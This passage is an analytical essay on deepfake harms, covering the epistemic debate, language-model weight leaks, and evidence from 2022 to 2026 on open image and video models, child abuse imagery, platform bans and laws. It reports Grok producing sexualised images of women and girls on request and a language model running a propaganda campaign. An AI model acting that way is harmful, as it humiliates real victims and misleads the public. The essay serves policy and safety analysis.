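Casper and colleagues named disinformation among their five risks but did not elaborate. Others predicted that fake videos would destroy people's ability to learn anything from recordings. The philosopher Habgood-Coote calls this prediction the "epistemic apocalypse" ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge") and argues against it in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*.

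Habgood-Coote takes the strongest version of the prediction from another philosopher, Regina Rini. In Rini's account, watching a video is rather like seeing the event, so viewers need not trust anyone's word. Recordings can therefore be used to expose false testimony, and the chance that a recording exists encourages people to tell the truth. Once realistic fakes are possible, viewers must trust whoever made the video, so it no longer provides an independent check on testimony.

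Habgood-Coote replies that viewers never relied on the camera alone. Someone who reads a thermometer depends on the people who designed and maintained it. Similarly, people can trust news photographs because newsrooms treat manipulation as misconduct and punish it. Deceptive deepfakes break the rules of this practice, as misleading edits and false captions already did. They make recordings less reliable to some degree, but recordings were already an imperfect source of knowledge and deepfakes don't make them worthless.

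History supports the view that widespread fakery doesn't make knowledge from recordings impossible, because people still learned from photographs when fakes were common. In 1869, after William Mumler had sold photographs supposedly showing ghosts, a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph from then on. Two years later, Eugène Appert staged atrocities of the Paris Commune with actors, pasted in the heads of real Communards, and sold the results as genuine. American newspapers routinely altered photographs from the 1880s until press photographers made accuracy part of their professional identity.

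The precedent is only partly comforting. The press took decades to establish those standards, and they work on professionals with a reputation to lose, whereas an anonymous account can post a fake and disappear. Habgood-Coote also stresses how crude deepfakes were, citing unconvincing 2022 videos of Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin, and how many pictures of the target they required. This point has held up poorly, since DreamBooth had already made a few photographs enough for still images, and better tools followed. The argument about social rules, however, doesn't depend on fakes being hard to make.

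Political effects require more than a convincing fake. Seger and colleagues describe CounterCloud, an experimental system that used a language model to find political articles, publish replies, and promote them through tweets and invented journalists. It showed that a machine could run much of a propaganda campaign, but not that the campaign would change anyone's mind. Eiras and colleagues add that swinging an election would take many accounts and enough traffic for platforms to detect. Both arguments concern what campaigns could do, and neither rests on measured changes in beliefs, votes or trust. They give a reason to expect political harm to lag behind the technology, which may help explain why the forum user had asked where all the deepfakes were. Intimate deepfakes don't need to convince anyone, since they can humiliate their victims even when every viewer knows they are fake.

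### Copying and releasing language models

Casper and colleagues forecast that more capable systems would spread as image generators had. Language models provide a test of this forecast, but only if one distinguishes copying a capability from weights becoming public, which the essay tends to treat as the same event. A rival can copy a capability and keep its own weights private, and weights can become public without any copying.

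Meta's language model LLaMA is an example of the second. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights only to researchers it had approved, and Seger and colleagues report that the weights leaked about a week later. Another project, RedPajama, then set out to reproduce LLaMA's training data and build an open equivalent, which was copying in the essay's sense. In July Meta itself released the successor, Llama 2. Better security could have prevented the leak, but not RedPajama's copying or Meta's release of Llama 2.

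Copying a model also became much cheaper. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that by September 2022 a developer could in theory train an equally powerful model for $450,000. These estimates support the forecast that others would catch up, but a company that catches up need not release its model's weights. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic both offered leading language models through services they controlled, and Google's DeepMind kept its model Chinchilla entirely private. Such competition still brings the dangers of racing, but each developer keeps control over its own model. The "anarchy" in the essay's title requires someone to release the weights or lose control of them.

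The need for a data centre limits who can create a large model much more than who can use or misuse one once its weights are public. Few organisations can afford to train the most advanced models, which in 2023 cost $10 million to $100 million each in computing alone. The largest version of Llama 2 was too big for an ordinary home computer, but Seger and colleagues calculated that anyone could rent suitable chips for about $4 an hour.

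Someone can also copy a model by training another model on its answers, without obtaining its weights or knowing how its developer built it. Meta's licence for Llama 2 prohibited using its output to train other large language models, but breaches of such licences are hard to trace. Closed models can be copied this way too, because their operators can block suspicious accounts but can't offer a useful service without giving answers. The essay's advice to keep a model's details confidential doesn't prevent this, and its proposed ban on copying output would be as hard to enforce as Meta's licence.

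A careful developer therefore gains more by withholding weights when open models are further behind. In May 2024 Eiras and colleagues found that open language models still performed worse than the best closed ones, but that the gap was steadily narrowing. Seger's group wanted developers to hold back dangerous models until society had built better defences. If a rival releases an equivalent model first, society has only until that release to build them.

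## Late 2022 to 2026: how open image and video models were used and restrained

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 later in November 2022, after Casper, Christoffersen and Yew had posted their essay. The company had used an automatic filter to remove sexual pictures from the training data. Unlike version 1's safety filter, which users could remove, this step shaped the model's weights. It was the first of several attempts to restrain open image models, and later open video models, while people kept using them to make intimate deepfakes.

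### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the backlash

Emad Mostaque, who had defended the open release in August, said the filter was meant to protect children. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. NSFW ("not safe for work") means sexual or otherwise explicit material. A model that has learned what children and sex look like can combine the two, so Mostaque thought an open model should not learn both.

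Some users accused the company of censorship, and a group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for a model without restrictions. One person quoted by Creative Bloq complained that the filter reacted to "every other classical painting". Mostaque replied that users could restore sexual content by fine-tuning. That was a fair answer to the charge of censorship, but it also acknowledged that the safeguard was limited.

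The complaint about false alarms was justified. Stability AI released version 2.1 with a looser filter on 7 December, and acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the original filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Version 2.0 was therefore worse at ordinary pictures of people. OpenAI had seen a similar side effect with DALL-E 2.

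Casper and Yew returned to this episode three years later in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee et al., 2025), which compares three generations of Stable Diffusion on the model-sharing platform Civitai. The paper counts the variants, meaning fine-tuned versions that users had uploaded, and separates those tagged as sexual from the others. The last column below is derived from the paper's figures.

| Version | Sexual pictures in training data | Sexual variants | Sexual variants per other variant | Other variants (approx.) |
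|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (2022) | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
| 2.x (2022) | Filtered out | 186 | 0.20 | 900 |
| SDXL (2023) | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 | 28,000 |

The number of sexual variants fell about 200-fold from version 1 to version 2, but their ratio to other variants fell only about 2.5-fold. Most of the drop in number happened because few people built anything on version 2. If version 2 had attracted as many other variants as version 1 and kept its own ratio of 0.20, it would have had about 15,000 sexual variants.

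Filtering may also have caused the low uptake. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who wrote that people had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't produce sexual content. But Stability AI had also changed the text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into numbers. Mostaque said OpenAI's encoder had recognized "loads of celebrities and artists" and the replacement did not, so popular prompts for a particular artist's style stopped working. Kamachee and colleagues accept that design changes and users' preferences may have contributed, and their counts can't separate these causes. The first filter's clumsiness can't be the whole explanation, because the figures for 2.x include version 2.1.

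SDXL's technical report doesn't say whether Stability AI filtered the training data. Kamachee and colleagues infer from the rise in sexual use that the company had gone back to training on sexual pictures. They may be right, but because they inferred this from usage, SDXL isn't independent evidence that unfiltered data leads to more sexual use.

People who already had version 1 could still use it after version 2 came out. The comparison shows that a filtered model didn't appeal to people who wanted sexual images while an unfiltered one was available, but it doesn't show how much abuse would have occurred if every open model had been filtered.

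A sexual variant also isn't necessarily abusive. Many people generate cartoons or invented adults. Kamachee and colleagues used sexual content as a proxy for abuse partly because searching for real abuse would have been unethical and possibly illegal. The proxy is reasonable for judging what a model can do, but it is a poor measure of how many people the model has harmed.

### Downloadable models of real people

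Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, came closer to measuring abuse by counting models made to depict particular people. On Civitai they found 34,439 model variants tagged "Celebrity", which users downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. Four-fifths of the variants used low-rank adaptation, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on file and leaves the original weights unchanged. Making one takes only a few dozen pictures and a good home computer, and the file is easy to share.

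The tag also covered people other than film stars. Over 1,000 of the variants had tags linking their subjects to Instagram, and one of these people had fewer than 10,000 followers there. About 2,800 users uploaded the models. Half of these users uploaded only one, while a single user uploaded 975. This supports Kapoor and colleagues' argument that a few skilled people can equip many unskilled ones.

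The researchers then labelled by hand more than 15,000 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, an open-weight model that the start-up Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. About 2,080 depicted identifiable people, 96% of whom were women. Deepfake models made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants. The comparison makes Stable Diffusion look somewhat better than it should, because its variants had accumulated over two years when other uses were common, but it still suggests that abusers will move to a better open model when one appears.

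For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, so they could not say how many of the downloads led to sexual images. Only about an eighth of the hand-labelled deepfake models had names that indicated sexual content. The true share was probably higher, because Civitai's ban on sexual depictions of real people gave uploaders a reason to be discreet. The study's figures also leave out models that people shared privately.

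Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had some experience of sexual deepfakes. These figures include teenagers who had only heard about or seen an image, so they don't measure how many were victims. They do show that the problem had spread well beyond celebrities, as the 2022 essay had feared.

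### Child sexual abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, has kept the most regular counts of AI-generated abuse material. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic images and videos in 2025. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, and girls appeared in 97% of the images for which analysts recorded the child's sex.

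In October 2026 the foundation said it had assessed 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of the year. According to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026), that was 40% more than the roughly 4,500 in all of 2025.

The rise is less steady than this suggests. The Internet Watch Foundation's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reports that the combined total of images and videos in 2025 was 14% above the 2024 total. The 2024 total must then have been about 7,000, nearly all of it still images. If the counts are comparable, still images fell by about a third in 2025 before rising sharply in 2026, while videos increased rapidly. The counts also depend on where analysts look and what people report to them, and they miss material that offenders keep offline or exchange through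 encrypted services.

British children also made 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, more than the 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of these fakes may have been made without AI.

The foundation's analysts write that open models "remain the tool of choice" for offenders who generate such images. They have seen offenders on hidden forums advise one another against services such as Grok Imagine, because a company could trace them. This evidence comes from particular forums and includes no figures for each model, but it fits the essay's claim that controlling access deters people who want to remain anonymous.

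### Open video models

By 2025 open models could also produce realistic video. Kamachee and colleagues chose ten families of open video models that users had downloaded from Hugging Face more than 10,000 times in a month. They then searched for the models' names on three general and three sexual Reddit forums, on Civitai, and on a site that archives Civitai's models.

Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion family accounted for 46% of the results on the sexual Reddit forums, and the Wan family from the Chinese company Alibaba accounted for 40%. Wan also accounted for 62% of the sexual models on Civitai and the archive, and for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai.

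Much of this reflects popularity, since Wan also accounted for 91% of the non-sexual videos on Civitai. Kamachee and colleagues say the HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video families are also used disproportionately for sexual content, but each had a larger share of sexual than of non-sexual content in only one of the three comparisons. Strong evidence shows that a few models dominate, but the evidence that they attract disproportionately sexual use is convincing mainly for Wan, and for Stable Video Diffusion on Reddit.

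The developers disclosed little about their precautions. Alibaba's technical report on its Wan model has one sentence on filtering out inappropriate content, and Wan's popularity suggests that the filter didn't work well. Only Nvidia's report on its Cosmos model describes tests for sexual content. None of the ten developers reported testing what a model could do after harmful fine-tuning, which is how people usually adapt open models for abuse. Five of the licences prohibited intimate deepfakes. Stable Video Diffusion's licence had two sections on the subject, but the model still topped the searches on the sexual forums.

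Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers, but only the makers of CogVideoX replied, saying briefly that they had done some filtering and testing. The researchers had read only English-language reports, so some developers may have disclosed more in Chinese. Without details of the filtering, nobody outside the companies can tell whether Alibaba filtered badly or users easily restored what it had removed.

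### Grok: mass abuse through a closed model

The worst burst of abuse in this period came from a closed model. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress or sexualise women and girls in photographs. Grok posted many of the results in the replies. Kamachee and colleagues cite an analysis by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who counted 7,751 sexualised images in one hour on 8 January 2026. That was the peak rate, and the "sexualised" category includes more than nude images. X restricted some of the images after a public outcry, but NBC News reported that Grok would still make them.

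Discussion on hobbyists' forums, which Kamachee and colleagues had sampled on Reddit a month earlier, was a poor guide to what would happen once a large social network gave its users an image editor. Grok accounted for 12.7% of the sexual results in their sample, but a larger share of the ordinary results.

Grok seriously complicates any simple contrast between safe closed models and dangerous open ones. xAI had the same kinds of control that OpenAI used with DALL-E 2, yet it had deliberately allowed sexual video in Grok Imagine. Grok's users didn't need a powerful computer, a fine-tuned model or any skill to humiliate a woman in front of her own followers. Unlike offenders on hidden forums, people who harass someone in public may not care that a company can trace them.

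X could at least restrict Grok for everyone within days, because the model was closed. The episode supports the essay's argument that developers should be held responsible for foreseeable misuse, but it also shows that withholding a model's weights does little to prevent misuse if the company doesn't use the control it retains.

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts the technologies behind intimate deepfakes into 11 categories, which help people create, distribute, find, host or make money from the images. The 2022 essay's chain of originator, copycatter and distributor leaves out several of these possible points of control, including search engines, app stores, and advertising and payment companies. The chain also has no obvious place for Grok, because one business supplied the model, the chatbot and the social network.

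### Bans on model-sharing platforms

One of the largest restraints on open models came in May 2025, when Civitai, under pressure from payment companies and new regulations, banned models designed to reproduce real people. The news site 404 Media called the ban a major blow to the makers of intimate deepfakes. Users then organised an effort to save more than 5,000 of the models and upload them to Hugging Face.

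Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content made without the subject's consent, but some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. The 2022 essay had called Hugging Face a "repeat offender" over a different model, and the company's slow response gives that criticism some support.

The re-uploads undid only part of the ban. Hawkins and colleagues had counted over 34,000 celebrity models on Civitai a few months earlier, so the re-uploaded collection was perhaps a seventh of that size, although it may have included the most popular ones. The ban also couldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded. In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched both platforms for words often associated with abusive models and found over 29,000 results, most of them on Civitai. A suggestive name doesn't prove what a model is for, so this figure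 doesn't show how well the ban was working.

Stricter enforcement seems to have had more effect on models of children. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model there designed to make realistic pictures of minors. Moderation can keep such models away from casual users, but it does not eliminate them. In December 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation found 202 on a single hidden forum, some of them trained on images of known victims.

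Deepfake communities had moved in the same way before. When Reddit banned its first deepfake forum in 2018, many members went to a dedicated website, MrDeepFakes. Ding and colleagues compare this pattern to whack-a-mole, but unlike in the game, a community loses some members and attention each time it moves.

### Laws on images, models and developers

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This requirement took effect in May 2026, too late to help the victims of the January peak in such images from Grok. The Federal Trade Commission, which the essay had looked to for action against developers, enforces it. Victims no longer need to sue to get an image removed, but the requirement applies only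 after publication and doesn't cover the models that generate the images.

Arkansas went further with Act 827 of April 2025, which lets the state's attorney general sue the developer or provider of an image generator that someone has used to make deepfakes, if it lacked "reasonable safeguards". This is close to the accountability that Casper, Christoffersen and Yew wanted. Its effect on open models will depend on what courts consider reasonable. A judge might give little weight to a removable safety filter but accept data filtering, even though users can partly reverse it. A state would also find it harder to collect damages from a foreign developer such as Alibaba than from an American one.

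Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and note that several make it a crime to create such images but don't clearly define who counts as the creator. The person who writes the prompt is an obvious candidate, but a law might also cover someone who fine-tuned the model or runs an "undressing" app.

In March 2026 a British bill to criminalise making, adapting, possessing or supplying AI models designed to produce child sexual abuse images was close to becoming law. By October, bdnews24.com reported, adapting or distributing such models was illegal, with prison terms of up to five years. The government has also moved to let authorised bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation test whether AI models can produce such images, which would otherwise put the testers at legal risk.

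The European Union was slower, and in March 2026 its institutions were still negotiating a directive that would criminalise similar models. The Internet Watch Foundation was still pressing for action in October (*IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*, 2026). As of March, the United States had no federal law specifically against such models, although prosecutors could use existing laws against many of the images. One federal district court had ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated abuse images.

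In 2024, networks on Telegram spread thousands of sexual deepfakes of people at more than 200 South Korean schools, universities and other institutions. South Korea then made it a crime even to possess or view such images. Over 80% of the people arrested were teenagers.

Laws against models designed for abuse avoid the objection that regulation would stifle useful technology, because such models have no legitimate use. These laws don't cover general models such as Wan or Stable Diffusion, which have legitimate uses, although offenders adapt them to make the specialised ones.

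### From curtailing research to safeguarding open models

In 2022 Casper, Christoffersen and Yew asked researchers to curtail work on more capable image and video generators. Casper and Yew don't repeat this request in their later paper with Kamachee. The three call powerful open-weight models "likely inevitable", say the models spread power more widely and help safety research, and look for ways to reduce harm without prohibiting them.

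The essay blamed OpenAI for starting the slide, but the later paper mainly uses DALL-E 2 as an example of a guarded release, and reports no evidence that anyone used it to make intimate deepfakes of particular people on a large scale. It instead places responsibility on developers who release poorly safeguarded weights and on platforms that host models designed for abuse.

Casper had meanwhile led *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025). Its co-authors include Elizabeth Seger and Rishi Bommasani, who had worked on opposite sides of the earlier debate about releasing weights. Kamachee and colleagues apply the same approach to video and recommend four kinds of precaution:

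- **Filtering the training data.** Users must then teach a model about sexual content before they can misuse it. Fine-tuning can do this, but it takes effort.
- **Unlearning.** After training, the developer suppresses an unwanted ability. Most current methods are brittle, though one kept an image model from relearning sexual content through 2,500 steps of further training.
- **Testing under fine-tuning.** Seger and colleagues had already asked for this.
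- **Staged release.** The developer watches how people use a model through a controlled service before publishing the weights.

Only staged release uses the controls of a closed model, and it works only until the weights are published. Filtering and unlearning are meant to build some protection into the weights. If researchers can make unlearning reliably resist fine-tuning, it could help keep an open model within the fixed scope of function the essay called for. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which Casper also co-wrote, found that filtering training data can make open language models harder to tamper with.

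Kamachee and colleagues reject the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that these precautions come too late because Wan and older versions of Stable Diffusion are already public. They compare intimate deepfakes with digital piracy, where one review found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined people could still find the material. Many perpetrators are teenagers with little skill, so small obstacles could deter them. Early choices also have lasting effects. Developers trained many models on LAION's image collection before researchers found child abuse images in it in December 2023, and people still use those models.

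The comparison with piracy is imperfect, because someone who can't pirate a film can buy it, while someone who wants to humiliate a classmate has no legal substitute. Teenagers also rarely run open models themselves and tend to use "undressing" apps, whose operators have the skill and a financial motive to get round a safeguard. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, found that 34 such services drew 24 million visitors in September 2023. Restrictions by app stores, search engines and payment companies may therefore deter teenagers more than filtering the training data would.

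The history of Stable Diffusion is a better answer to the objection. Many users stayed with version 1 when version 2 disappointed them, but they took up SDXL in large numbers once it offered better pictures and few obstacles to sexual content. Had Stability AI safeguarded SDXL effectively, people making intimate deepfakes would have had to work harder or stay with a weaker model, at least until another developer released a better one. Safeguards on a new model can't withdraw models that are already public, but they can stop abusers from automatically benefiting from each improvement in quality.
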